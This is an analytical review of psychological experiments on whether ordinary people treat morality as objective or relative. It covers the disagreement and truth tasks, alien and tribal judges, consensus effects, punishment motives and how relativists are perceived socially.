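Goodwin and Darley concluded that people see "a strong objective component" in their core ethical beliefs, and others often cited the study as evidence that ordinary people lean towards realism. But the first major finding they listed was that people were not consistent from one ethical issue to the next. In 2009 they said that the data only partly supported what psychologists call naive realism, the tendency to treat one's own perceptions and preferences as correct. Some participants were subjectivists even about flagrant wrongs, and most treated some issues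 as more objective than others.

Pölzler went further in 2016 and argued that neither task separates realists from anti-realists. Calling a statement true implies only that it is truth-apt and true, which a relativist or subjectivist can accept as readily as a realist. An error theorist would call every such statement false. By Pölzler's reckoning, only non-cognitivists should choose "opinion" or deny that there is a correct answer, and they would have given 62 per cent of the ethical answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second.

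Pölzler objects that both parties in the disagreement task belonged to the same culture. Suppose a student believes that moral truth depends on the standards of one's society. She learns that another participant, presumably also at Princeton, sees nothing wrong with cheating on an exam. Their society condemns cheating, so she should say that the other person is mistaken, as a realist would. Participants gave this response in about 70 per cent of answers to the disagreement task, but these answers are evidence only against subjectivism, not against cultural relativism.

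The objection to the disagreement task seems to me hard to answer. If it holds, the objectivist answers include an unknown number of relativists. But choosing "opinion" in the truth task doesn't show that someone is a non-cognitivist. People say "in my opinion the bridge will hold" about something that will turn out true or false, and a student who thinks morality varies from person to person has good reason to choose the same word. Goodwin and Darley had explained that their questions group subjectivism and non-cognitivism together, in contrast to objectivism. If so, the non-objectivist answers mix subjectivists and non-cognitivists, and the truth task can't separate them. Both problems make the survey weaker support for lay realism than it first seemed.

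Pölzler then asks why the answers are mixed. Some students might be consistent realists and others consistent anti-realists, or individual students might answer differently on different issues. The counts of students whose answers varied, 37 of 50 and 67 of 76, favour the second explanation. Jennifer Wright and her colleagues call this pattern metaethical pluralism, and Pölzler concludes that morality seems objective to most people on some issues but not on others.

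Counting the people who give mixed answers exaggerates the evidence for pluralism. A convinced objectivist who ticks the wrong box one time in ten would have only a 43 per cent chance of giving matching answers to eight statements, so more than half of such people would look like pluralists. The better evidence is that answers vary with the issue. Random slips would not explain why 61 per cent of students called a statement about robbery true and only 2 per cent said the same of a statement about abortion.

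It is less obvious that a pluralist can't also be a realist. Realism requires only that some moral statements be objectively true, and a student who is an objectivist about robbery but not about abortion seems to accept that. Pölzler replies that traditional metaethical theories are about all moral statements and assume that they all have the same kind of meaning. A realist in this sense thinks that the abortion statement also aims at an objective fact, so the student has rejected the theory. But Thomas Nagel, an objectivist whom Goodwin and Darley mention, allows that in some dilemmas there may be decisive support for two incompatible courses of action. A student who shared his view might well deny that there was a correct answer about assisted death. Pluralism does undermine the claim that morality as a whole strikes ordinary people as objective, which is the starting point of the presumptive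 argument.

### Strangers from two cultures

In 2004, Shaun Nichols found mixed answers when he asked participants about two characters from different cultures who disagree over whether it is okay to hit people. Each character insists that everyone he knows agrees with him. Participants could side with either character, or say that there is no fact of the matter about the unqualified claim that hitting people is okay, because different cultures believe different things and the claim is "not absolutely true or false".

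According to Pölzler's summary, 42.5 per cent of participants gave this last answer in the first experiment, and 30, 32 and 22 per cent did so in three further experiments. These figures exclude participants who also seemed to be relativists about ordinary physical facts, since Nichols thought they might be confused. He didn't regard the results as a clear victory for realism, and Pölzler agrees.

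The last answer fits cultural relativism much better than anti-realism in general. An error theorist thinks there is a fact of the matter, because on that view the claim is false. A non-cognitivist would reject the word "absolutely", which suggests that the claim might be true or false in some other way. Pölzler puts most trust in Nichols's fifth experiment, in which participants could answer more plainly that there was no objective fact independent of what different people think. A third of them chose that answer.

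Surprisingly many of Nichols's participants denied that there is an objective fact about gratuitous violence, especially given how Goodwin and Darley's Princeton students answered about robbery. But Nichols's participants were judging between two strangers from different cultures, while the Princeton students were defending their own view against someone much like themselves. The questions were also worded differently, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered.

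In four of the experiments, Nichols also gave participants a standard test of whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Those who had denied that there was an objective fact drew the distinction as clearly as people usually do. Whatever they meant by that denial, they still treated hitting people as a moral matter.

### Letting participants say what is moral

Another explanation of the spread is that students and researchers disagreed about what counts as ethics. A student who regards abortion as a private medical choice might call the statement about it an opinion for the same reason she calls a view about Sinatra one. Her answer would then be no evidence of how she regards morality.

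Wright, Grandjean and McWhite tested this in *The meta-ethical grounding of our moral beliefs* (2013). They used Goodwin and Darley's two tasks but let participants decide which statements were moral. Pölzler and Wright report that the share of objectivist answers still ranged from 5 per cent to 85 per cent among the statements that most participants classed as moral. In one experiment, 34 of 47 participants were objectivists about some issues but not others, as were all 63 participants in a study the same researchers published in 2014. Several other teams have since found similar variation.

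Wright and her colleagues also asked participants to explain their answers, and these explanations at least roughly matched the positions the answers were meant to indicate. This counts against the suggestion that people's answers vary because they don't know what they are saying. But Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants in such studies don't interpret the questions as researchers intend.

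Wright and her colleagues favour the explanation that people use objectivity to regulate tolerance. The more firmly people think an action should be prohibited, the more objective they take its wrongness to be, and when they want to leave a choice to others, they treat the question as one on which people may reasonably differ. This would account for the gap between robbery and abortion. It would also make the answers poor evidence about metaphysics, because someone who wanted to leave an abortion decision to the woman could deny that there was a correct answer without having thought about what makes moral statements true.

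### When the two tasks disagree

Goodwin and Darley added the two tasks together on the assumption that both measured the same attitude. Leaving aside the answers they couldn't classify, the tasks agreed in 61 of 89 ethical answers in the first experiment and in 128 of 144 in the second. But nearly all of those answers concerned wrongs that almost everyone condemns. When most people give the objectivist answer to both questions, the answers will usually match even if the questions are largely unrelated.

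In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo used both measures with 384 American participants recruited online. For the disagreement measure, each participant considered slavery, women's suffrage or same-sex marriage. Those who considered slavery read about Allison, a student from their own town who thinks that slavery is not morally wrong, and imagined a friend who thinks that it is. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. They did the same for Jessica, who holds Allison's view but lives in eighteenth-century America, where most people accept slavery. For the truth measure, every participant rated statements on all three subjects, including "slavery is not morally wrong", from 1 (best described as true or false) to 7 (best described as an opinion).

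Nearly everyone thought the end of slavery was a good thing, with an average rating of 6.70 out of 7, but the statement about slavery averaged only 3.71 on the truth measure, barely on the "true or false" side of the midpoint. The statement about same-sex marriage averaged 4.91. In a separate experiment with Goodwin and Darley's original three options, 56 per cent of answers on the three subjects were "opinion". Goodwin and Darley had expected a broader sample than theirs to be more objectivist, because fewer people in it would have met sceptical arguments about morality. These figures do not support that expectation, although the statements were different from theirs.

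The correlation between the two measures was only 0.27, so each accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance in the other. Careless answering is unlikely to explain this, because each measure was internally consistent. Participants who thought that either Allison or the friend must be wrong usually thought the same of Jessica and the friend (a correlation of 0.82), and their truth ratings for the three subjects were also closely correlated.

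The two measures were also related to largely different beliefs. People who said that somebody must be wrong were more likely to think there had been moral progress on particular matters such as slavery and voting rights. People who classed the statements as true or false were slightly more likely to believe in moral progress in general, and slightly less likely to believe that people get what they deserve. All the associations were small, the largest being 0.24.

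Uttich and her colleagues suggest that the disagreement measure may roughly capture relativism and the truth measure non-cognitivism, which is close to what Pölzler argues from the definitions alone. Someone can coherently reject one position and accept the other. Uttich and her colleagues also consider that philosophers' distinctions may have little to do with how people answer, and that it may matter more whether a question is about something concrete, such as slavery, or about morality in general. The usual vocabulary doesn't help distinguish these possibilities. Moss (2025) lists five pairs of labels that researchers have used for the same two positions, including "realism and antirealism" and "absolutism and relativism".

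*Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measurement* distinguishes the belief that moral truth is independent from the belief that it is universal, and relates both to people's willingness to harm those who violate norms. People who believed moral truth is universal were more willing to harm violators, while those who believed it is independent were less willing. A questionnaire that counted both groups as objectivists could have found no relation between objectivism and willingness to harm.

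## Experiments that vary who disagrees

If two Americans disagree about which side of the road people should drive on in the United States, one of them is mistaken, even though only convention makes that so. Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, uses this example to explain why moral disputes between neighbours reveal so little about people's views of morality. Pölzler objected to Goodwin and Darley's disagreement task because objectivists and cultural relativists should give different answers only when the two parties live by different standards. Nichols's two characters came from different cultures, but learning whether that mattered would require comparing them with two characters from the same culture.

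### Classmates, tribesmen and aliens

Sarkissian and colleagues made such a comparison in 2011 with 223 introductory philosophy students at Baruch College in New York. The students read about two crimes. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by at random. In each case, one of the student's classmates thinks the act was wrong and somebody else thinks it was permissible.

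Some students read that the person who disagreed was Sam, who goes to their own college and enjoys watching football. Others read that it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. The rest read that it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial that has no interest in friendship or love and mainly wants to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. All the students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

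The ratings averaged 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The standard deviation within each group was above 2, at least as large as if the students had picked numbers at random. The average of 4.4 therefore means that the students were divided rather than mostly unsure.

Sarkissian and colleagues used five further studies to test other explanations. American students might have thought it improper to call someone from another culture wrong, so the researchers repeated the study with 151 students in Singapore, where they expected people to give more weight to communal norms. The ratings fell again, but less steeply. The judge's identity accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in Singapore, compared with 16 per cent at Baruch, and the Singapore result only just reached statistical significance.

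Students might also have given different answers without realizing it. When people regard a difference between their own judgements as a bias, it tends to disappear once they see the cases together, so Sarkissian and colleagues showed Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar to each of 61 students at the College of Charleston. The average answers were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7. These students apparently stood by the difference, although seeing the three judges side by side may have suggested that their answers ought to differ.

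Another study, with 118 Charleston students, varied who committed the crime. One kind of relativist judges an act by the standards of the place where it happens. On that view, only one standard applies to Horace's act, so if an alien and a classmate disagree about it, at least one of them must be wrong. The researchers told some students that the killer and the stabber were American and others that they were Algerian. Overall, the criminal's nationality made no reliable difference, while the judge's identity mattered as before. If these students were relativists, they were applying the standards of the person judging.

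To check whether students would say that a Mamilon could be right about anything, Sarkissian and colleagues gave 88 students at Duke University either moral or factual disputes with a Mamilon. The moral disputes were about a man who robs his employer, the Red Cross, to pay for a second holiday, and a woman who goes shopping instead of taking a sick child to hospital as she had promised. In the factual disputes, the Mamilon thinks that pasta grows on trees and that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. Ratings averaged 3.3 for the moral disputes and 5.5 for the factual ones.

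In the last study, 90 more Duke students considered the same cases. Some rated whether at least one of the two beliefs must be incorrect, and others rated whether at least one of the two people must lack good reason for their belief. Students were less willing to say that somebody was incorrect in the moral cases (2.9) than in the factual ones about pasta and Napoleon (4.7). But they were more willing to say that somebody lacked good reason in the moral cases (4.4) than in the factual ones (3.0). They evidently distinguished false beliefs from unreasonable ones.

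Two results of this last study fit poorly with the relativist reading. A relativist who thinks the Mamilon's verdict is true by Mamilon standards would presumably think he had good reason for it, yet these students leaned slightly towards saying he did not. And 4.7 is a low rating for the claim that somebody is incorrect about Napoleon's helicopter. If students hesitated to call a Mamilon incorrect even about that, some of their hesitation over the robbery may have had nothing to do with morality.

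### Taking in another way of life

Sarkissian and colleagues conclude that people have no fixed commitment to objectivism, and that they move towards relativism as they come to take seriously ways of life very different from their own. They compare this with how people judge the claim that a day has twenty-four hours. Someone thinking only of the earth will take the claim as a plain fact, but once reminded that other planets rotate at other speeds, she may decide that it is true only here. Joshua Knobe, a co-author, had described the team's first results in a 2010 essay published by the National Humanities Center, *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* He suggested that people's answers to questions about moral truth depend on whether they can imagine how a claim could be true for some people and false for others, not on a theory they already hold.

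The comparison with days assumes that a person who thinks of the Pentars is better informed about morality than one who doesn't, which the ratings can't establish. We know that the length of a day depends on the planet, so a person who thinks of other planets is better informed about days. Realists and relativists dispute whether thinking of the Pentars informs people about morality in the same way. A realist could say that the students saw the matter clearly when Sam was the judge, and that a vivid story about aliens then confused them.

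### Names, faces and employers

Features of an opponent other than cultural distance can also change people's answers. Beebe, in *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments* (2014), first asked 192 students at the University at Buffalo about an unnamed "someone" who disagreed with them. Students said that one of the two must be mistaken in 34 per cent of answers about ethical claims, compared with 64 per cent for factual claims and 10 per cent for claims about taste.

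When Beebe replaced "someone" with a named fellow student, such as Madeline B., a senior biology major, the figure for ethical claims rose to 43 per cent. When he first asked students how much their society disagreed about a claim, and then whether both sides could be correct, it fell to 29 per cent. These differences are small and come from separate studies. Beebe also counted every answer as an independent observation although each student gave several, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

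His next experiment was better controlled, because he assigned 360 online participants to different versions of the same questionnaire. They read that a man called Mark held a view about stem cell research, about lying for a friend accused of murder, or about cutting up the American flag to clean a bathroom. Participants who disagreed with Mark said whether both of them could be correct. Of those who saw no picture of Mark, 46 per cent said that somebody must be mistaken, compared with between 60 and 67 per cent of those who saw his face. Whether he looked trustworthy or untrustworthy, dominant or submissive, made no reliable difference, although Beebe had expected threatening faces to make people more tentative.

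Beebe also asked 160 people about a chief executive who disagrees with somebody about whether harming the environment is wrong. When the executive saw nothing wrong with it and his company polluted, 75 per cent said one party must be mistaken. When he held the same opinion but his company protected the environment, 43 per cent said so, even though the company's record has no bearing on whether his opinion is true.

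Beebe suspects that concrete opponents make people take a disagreement more seriously, though he allows that Madeline might have had her effect because she belonged to the same university. Concreteness can't explain why Sarkissian and colleagues found lower ratings for the Mamilons than for Sam, because they took care to make the Mamilons vivid. But Beebe's experiments weaken the inference from those ratings to relativism. If a picture of Mark can move answers by 14 points or more, different answers about an alien are not enough to show that people think moral truth varies with the judge.

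### Disagreeing without anyone being wrong

Philosophers have long used disagreement to argue against relativism. If Jim says that Dylan did wrong and a man from a distant culture replies, "No, he didn't," they plainly disagree. But if Kara in Australia says "It's raining here" and Tim in Boston says "It's not raining here," they don't, because both can be right. The natural explanation is that Jim's claim and the other man's can't both be true. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018), call two claims exclusionary if at least one of them has to be false, and they doubt that disagreement always involves such claims. If one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and the other says "No, let's get a beer," they disagree, though neither has said anything that could be false.

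They tested this on moral claims with 248 online participants. In their story, Sam tells a classmate that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In other versions, an Amazonian tribesman or an alien takes Sam's place. Some participants rated whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, and their ratings fell from 5.1 for Sam to 4.4 for the tribesman and 3.8 for the alien. Others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No", and their ratings stayed high, at 5.6 for Sam, 5.0 for the tribesman and 5.4 for the alien.

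A second experiment, with 521 participants, dropped Jim's "No" and asked some of them whether the two speakers disagreed. Their average rating was about 6 whoever the other speaker was, while ratings for "one must be incorrect" fell from 5.4 to 4.7 and then 4.2. In a third experiment, an alien claimed that Napoleon used to go into battle in a helicopter. Participants thought both that Jim could reject this by saying "No" (5.6) and that somebody must be incorrect (5.2). When the alien defended the stabbing, those ratings were 5.1 and 3.7.

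Khoo and Knobe conclude that people see some moral disputes as real disagreements in which neither side need be wrong. They think the speakers are making competing proposals about which norms their conversation should adopt, much like the friends deciding between coffee and beer. They use this account to support a relativist theory of what moral words mean. Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023) go further in *It's common sense*, saying that people can disagree without believing anything.

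The distinction bears on an objection to the earlier studies, raised by a commenter on Knobe's essay, that participants might be treating an alien's "wrong" as a foreign word spelled like ours. Britons use "table a motion" to mean putting it forward and Americans use it to mean postponing it, so when one says that the chair tabled the motion and the other says she didn't, both can be right. But if participants had thought the word was different, they should have hesitated to say that the alien and Jim disagreed, and they hardly hesitated.

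Beebe uses this distinction to argue that most existing questions about moral disagreement, including those in his own earlier studies, measure whether people take two judgements to be exclusionary. They don't measure objectivism, because they leave out why the correct judgement is correct. Goodwin and Darley's truth task doesn't even measure exclusion, since it doesn't involve anyone who disagrees.

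Beebe thinks the data are still useful because theories of moral language make different predictions about when people will say that two disagreeing judges can't both be right. If moral truth is the same for everyone, it shouldn't matter who the judges are, since at least one of them will always be wrong. If "stealing is wrong" just means "I disapprove of stealing", a person who says it and a person who denies it can always both be right. People's answers match neither prediction, and Beebe thinks they best fit a theory on which "wrong", like "I", contributes something different to a sentence depending on who says it and where. That inference holds only if participants assumed that both judges had the same act in mind.

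### Did the alien understand the stabbing?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, doubt that participants assumed the tribesman and the American were judging the same act. In the story, Dylan stabs a passer-by at random, but the victim is not described as unwilling. Participants might have supposed that the tribesman took the stabbing for a ritual to which the victim had agreed. They could then think the tribesman was right about the act he had in mind and the American was right about the one that took place.

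The legal philosopher Brian Leiter had raised a similar worry in a comment on Knobe's essay, pointing out that the peoples in Herodotus's story about the dead may have disagreed about the soul rather than about morality.

Sousa and colleagues began by repeating the original design with 615 American adults recruited online. Their average ratings resemble those from the earlier studies.

| Study | Judge from the same culture | Judge from a remote tribe | Alien judge |
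|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 223 Baruch students | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 61 Charleston students | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Khoo and Knobe, first experiment | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Khoo and Knobe, second experiment | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Sousa and colleagues, repeat of the original design | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The ratings fall from left to right in every row, so the effect of distance is not due to chance. But in the two largest samples, the average rating for the alien was slightly above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Participants in those samples were divided about the alien and, on balance, were not relativists.

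After the main question, Sousa and colleagues asked participants what they had assumed about the second judge. Participants generally agreed that the American student had understood that the victim didn't want to be harmed (5.7). They were less sure that the tribesman had understood this (4.5) and tended to deny that the alien had (3.4). Those who assumed more understanding were also more likely to say that one of the judges must be mistaken.

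This explains only part of the effect. The tribesman's average was 0.9 points below the American's, and the alien's was 1.5 below. When Sousa and colleagues controlled for the two assumptions they had measured in every group, the gaps were still 0.7 and 1.1. Other misunderstandings, which they did not control for, may account for some of the remainder. Participants may also have reported assumptions that made sense of an answer they had already given.

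They then rewrote the stories. Horace's counterpart now killed a healthy child because he found the child physically unattractive, and the stabber attacked an innocent person against their will. The second judge thought the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong", so that participants would not mistake this view for a false claim about American opinion. The researchers also replaced the rating scale with three answers: only Sam, the American who condemned the act, was correct; both judges were correct; or there was no truth of the matter.

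A further experiment used only the stabbing and the alien, and varied what the alien could feel and understand. The first of these experiments had 244 participants and the second had 238.

| Second judge | Only the American who condemns the act is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Member of a remote tribe | 74% | 15% | 11% |
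| Alien that feels neither love nor pain | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Alien that feels pain and understands human pain | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Alien that feels no pain but understands human pain | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Alien that neither feels nor understands pain | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Most participants sided only with the American, except when the second judge was an alien that might not understand what being stabbed is like. Sousa and colleagues infer that most of the apparent relativism came from the alien's failure to understand the act rather than from its values.

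Some people still seem to be drawn towards relativism when the one who disagrees has a mind unlike ours, even if there is no misunderstanding about the act. Sousa and colleagues found no reliable difference between the American and the tribesman when they combined the answers "both are correct" and "no truth of the matter". But the share of participants who chose "both are correct", the answer that most directly expresses relativism, rose from 4 per cent for the American to 15 per cent for the tribesman. For aliens that understood pain, the share was 6 per cent if they also felt it and 23 per cent if they didn't.

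Misunderstanding is also an odd explanation for relativist answers. If a juror convicts the wrong man because she misread a document, her verdict is understandable but still mistaken. A judge who wrongly thinks that the victim consented seems mistaken in the same way, so participants who imagined such an error should have been more willing to say that somebody was wrong.

Sousa and colleagues reply that participants treat some false beliefs differently. They compare the tribesman with a supporter of abortion rights who thinks that a fetus is not yet a person. An opponent of abortion will call that person's moral judgement mistaken, because the dispute about fetuses will persist. Participants may have assumed that the tribesman would condemn the stabbing as soon as somebody explained it, so that he and the American had no real moral dispute. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with Khoo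 and Knobe's finding that people think the alien and Jim do disagree. Perhaps people say that any two speakers who contradict each other "disagree", even when they are talking at cross purposes.

### How much relativism is left

Two experiments in which the act takes place inside the tribe provide the best evidence against the relativist reading. Baako, a Mamilon, kills his healthy child because he finds the child unattractive, and his people think this is permissible. An outsider says that what he did is "inherently wrong", independently of any prevailing cultural norms. In the second experiment, with 254 participants, 92 per cent said that the outsider was correct, and 81 per cent said so when Baako was instead an elder who stabbed an innocent young man to demonstrate his power.

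Sousa and colleagues think that perceived injustice explains these answers. When Baako instead killed a child dying of a contagious disease, 37 per cent agreed that the act was inherently wrong, and 43 per cent agreed when he stabbed a young man as a rite of passage. So people may accept another culture's standards for some acts but not for flagrant injustice.

These questions avoid the same-culture problem, because a cultural relativist should say that the outsider is incorrect. They are less effective at ruling out subjectivism. A person who thinks wrongness depends on her own attitudes could agree that it doesn't depend on cultural norms, though she might object to the word "inherently".

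Sousa and colleagues also warn against treating their objectivists as realists. Someone may insist that only one side is right about whether 2 + 2 = 4 because the other answer seems absurd to her, without believing in a realm of numbers. The opposing view on killing a child for his looks may have seemed just as absurd to participants.

These results support the claim that a minority of people think judges from very different backgrounds can disagree even about a flagrant wrong and both be right, and that this minority grows as the judges' backgrounds become more different. For killing and stabbing, the results contradict the stronger claim that most people turn relativist once they take other ways of life seriously.

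The minority may be larger for lesser wrongs. Sarkissian and colleagues got their lowest ratings for the Mamilon from the Duke students who read about the robbery and the broken promise (3.3 and 2.9, compared with 4.4 for the killing and stabbing at Baruch). Robbing someone and breaking a promise are both unjust, so the hypothesis of Sousa and colleagues implies that most people should be objectivists about them too. But Sousa and colleagues tested their clearer wording only on killings and stabbings.

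## Experiments on consensus, rivalry and social image

The small difference Beebe found when he first asked students how much their society disagreed suggests that the opponent's identity isn't the only thing that affects people's answers. Other experimenters have kept the moral issue fixed and changed how many people agree about it, how two people argue about it, how much the wrongdoer seems to deserve punishment, or who will see the answer. None of these has an obvious bearing on whether moral truth depends on attitudes, yet most shift people's answers.

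### Agreement as a clue

In *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012), Goodwin and Darley found that people treat a moral statement as more objective when they think their society widely accepts it. The correlation was very strong but hard to interpret because, as Moss, Montealegre and colleagues note in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), participants also thought that the statements they agreed with most strongly were the most widely accepted. Perceived consensus still predicted judgements of objectivity after Goodwin and Darley controlled for how strongly participants agreed with each statement.

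People who think there is a fact of the matter may for that reason expect others to have noticed it. Goodwin and Darley therefore varied how much agreement participants perceived while keeping the issue the same. Participants who perceived more agreement gave more objectivist answers.

It isn't clear why the number of people who agree with a moral claim should affect whether it is objective. A relativist may think that murder is wrong because her society condemns it, but she has no reason to think that a large enough majority makes the wrongness objective. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that people who take consensus into account are nevertheless reasoning well, because agreement can be evidence that a moral claim is universally true, even though it doesn't make the claim universally true.

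Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student asks ten people whether it is wrong to read a flatmate's letters, and nine say yes. She thinks either that the question has a single true answer, which each person finds nine times out of ten, or that it has none and people answer by their own standards, which favour yes and no equally often. A nine-to-one split in either direction should turn up about 39 per cent of the time if there is a single truth, and about 2 per cent of the time if there isn't. If she began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, she should now be about 95 per cent confident that there is a single truth. If the ten people had split evenly, she should have been less than 1 per cent confident, because an even split is much more likely when there is no single truth.

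Ayars and Nichols report several experiments in which people used consensus to infer whether a claim was universally true. They acknowledge that some issues seem so plainly relative or universal that no amount of agreement would change people's minds. In their final study, people who rejected universalism were not simple subjectivists, and still regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken. For example, someone might think that both sides could be right about whether to help a dying friend to die, but that anyone who recommended helping a friend to die because of a broken leg would be wrong.

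The calculation depends heavily on the second possibility, however. A sensible relativist wouldn't expect her neighbours to answer at random, because they grew up together and probably share most of their standards. If nine in ten of them share the standard that condemns reading other people's letters, a nine-to-one split is just as likely without a single truth as with one, and the student has learned nothing about whether there is one. Agreement is good evidence of a single truth only if people reached their opinions largely independently.

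Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, argue that the inference itself threatens this independence, and they test the argument with computer simulations. Suppose that seven people in a group of ten condemn an act. Everyone notices the majority and infers that there is a single truth. The three dissenters want their beliefs to be consistent, so they conclude that they are probably wrong and change their minds. A newcomer would then find unanimous agreement, although nobody had learned anything new about the act.

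Even independent agreement would support universalism but not realism. Almost everyone finds the smell of rotting meat disgusting without learning this from others, but it is disgusting because human noses are alike. A more mundane explanation of the effect is that news of a divided public makes people less sure of their own opinion.

### Arguing to win

In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity* (2017), Matthew Fisher, Joshua Knobe, Brent Strickland and Frank Keil had some participants discuss a controversial topic cooperatively and others competitively. Afterwards, those who had cooperated were less inclined to agree that there was an objective truth about the topic. Fisher and his colleagues ran further experiments to rule out other explanations and concluded that the difference came from the participants' mindset, with people who argue to learn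 coming to see the truth as more subjective than people who argue to win.

Fisher and his colleagues also concluded that people are objectivists about such issues by default and that cooperation weakens this attitude. Moss and colleagues point out that the evidence for a default is weak. Fisher's team did not measure participants' views before the conversations, but took a baseline for each issue from studies of other people. If those people were more objectivist than the participants, cooperation would seem to have lowered objectivism even if competition had really raised it. The difference between the two kinds of conversation doesn't depend on the baseline, so this objection doesn't affect it.

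Moss and colleagues also find it strange that wanting to learn should make people relativists, because if there is no fact of the matter there is nothing to learn. But someone who listens in order to learn may discover that her opponent has better reasons than she expected, and may then feel something like the moral ambivalence that David Wong describes. Someone who is trying to win looks for faults and is less likely to discover this. On this reading, mindset matters because it affects which evidence people notice, and the explanation is closer to that of Ayars and Nichols than it first appears.

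### An old thief and a young one

Mackie suggested in 1977 that people have a motive for treating morality as objective, since they want their moral judgements to have authority over others. Rose and Nichols, in *From punishment to universalism* (2019), tested a more specific version of this idea, that the wish to punish makes people insist there is one right answer. They call that attitude universalism, meaning simply the rejection of relativism.

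The first study recruited 71 American adults online. Some read about Don, who discriminated against someone because of race, and others about Keith, who helped a terminally ill friend to die. In each case two classmates disagreed about whether the act was wrong. Participants were more likely to say that one of the classmates must be wrong about Don (an average of 3.8 on a six-point scale) than about Keith (3.0), and they wanted to punish Don far more. But discrimination and assisted death differ in many other ways, so this comparison shows little by itself.

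The next experiment kept the crime the same. On his last day at work, Don moves $5,000 from a wealthy client's account into his own. Some of the 93 participants read that he was 70 and in poor health, and others that he was 20 and in good health. All of them then read that two classmates disagreed about whether stealing $5,000 from a company client is wrong, a question that doesn't depend on Don's age. Participants who read about the young thief wanted more punishment (4.8 against 4.1 on a six-point scale) and were more likely to say that one of the classmates must be wrong (4.8 against 4.2).

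Rose and Nichols then compared causal models of these answers. A model in which Don's age affects the wish to punish, which in turn affects the judgement about the classmates, fitted the data well. A model in which age affects the judgement first, and the judgement then affects the wish to punish, did not, though in this experiment the test rejected it by only a modest margin. Participants also answered the question about the classmates before the one about punishment, which makes it harder to be confident about the causal order.

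In a final experiment, 126 people read that Don had refused to hire a man because of race. In one version a judge sentences him to between 20 years and life in prison, and in the other nobody reports him. Rose and Nichols reasoned that a harsh sentence would satisfy the wish to punish. They replaced the question about disagreement with one about whether it is "an absolute truth" that Don's behaviour was wrong. The average answer was 4.6 after the harsh sentence and 5.1 when nobody reported him. Participants' reported mood was unrelated to their answers.

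The new question avoids the same-culture problem that affects the disagreement task. But Rose and Nichols did not ask about punishment this time, so they did not check whether the man's sentence had changed participants' wish to punish him. Participants might have been reluctant to join in condemning a man who had already received a life sentence for rejecting a job application.

The differences in the last two experiments are modest, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation. They are still much larger than the effect of showing people disgusting pictures, which moved answers by 0.09 on a five-point scale in one representative experiment. Rose and Nichols conclude that lay universalism is poor evidence for universalism to the extent that it comes from a wish to punish.

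### How relativists look to other people

Moss and colleagues propose that people's answers are partly messages to others. Someone who says that both sides of a moral dispute can be right shows that she will tolerate disagreement, while someone who says that one side must be wrong shows that she won't. On this view, people's answers vary across issues because the impression they want to make varies. The answers can send these messages only if other people read them that way, so most of the studies test whether they do.

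In the first, 210 American adults read about John, who had supposedly been asked whether two people who disagree about a moral issue can both be correct. Half read that he thought there could be "at most only one correct answer", and the other half that he thought each person could be correct by their own standards. Participants thought the relativist John was far more tolerant. The test statistics imply a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a one-sentence difference. They also thought he was kinder, had a better character, and would make a better colleague, friend or romantic partner, with gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations. They rated the objectivist John as slightly more serious about morality, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

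When 200 other participants rated an objectivist and a relativist side by side, they again rated the relativist as more tolerant and the objectivist as more morally serious. This time the difference in moral seriousness was statistically reliable, but it was only about a quarter as large as the difference in tolerance, relative to the spread of participants' answers.

Moss and colleagues worried that participants might imagine that the person's view applied only to controversial issues, so in a supplementary study they stated explicitly that it applied to all moral issues. Even so, 42 per cent of participants thought that the view of at least one of the two people they rated applied only to some. The results held when these participants were excluded, but it is striking how often people did not take a general statement about morality literally.

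In the third study, each of 440 participants rated sixteen fictional people who agreed or disagreed with them about particular issues, such as racial discrimination. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations. These figures are calculated from the published test statistics and leave out variation between participants and between issues.

| Trait | When the person agrees with the participant | When the person disagrees with the participant |
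|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | Relativist ahead by 0.7 | Relativist ahead by 0.8 |
| Holds strong moral beliefs | Objectivist ahead by 0.7 | Objectivist ahead by 0.6 |
| Likely to think badly of those who disagree | Objectivist ahead by 0.9 | Objectivist ahead by 1.0 |
| Empathic | Relativist ahead by 0.2 | Relativist ahead by 0.5 |
| Morally good | Objectivist ahead by 0.2 | Relativist ahead by 0.3 |
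| Good to have as a colleague, neighbour or friend | No reliable difference | Relativist ahead by 0.5 |

People prefer an opponent who concedes that both sides might be right, but think slightly less of an ally who makes the same concession. Objectivist allies had the largest advantage over relativist allies on incest between father and daughter, racial discrimination and shooting into a crowd, though Moss and colleagues warn against reading much into individual issues picked out afterwards. Even participants who were objectivists about an issue rated relativists as more tolerant, so people were not simply favouring those who shared their metaethical view.

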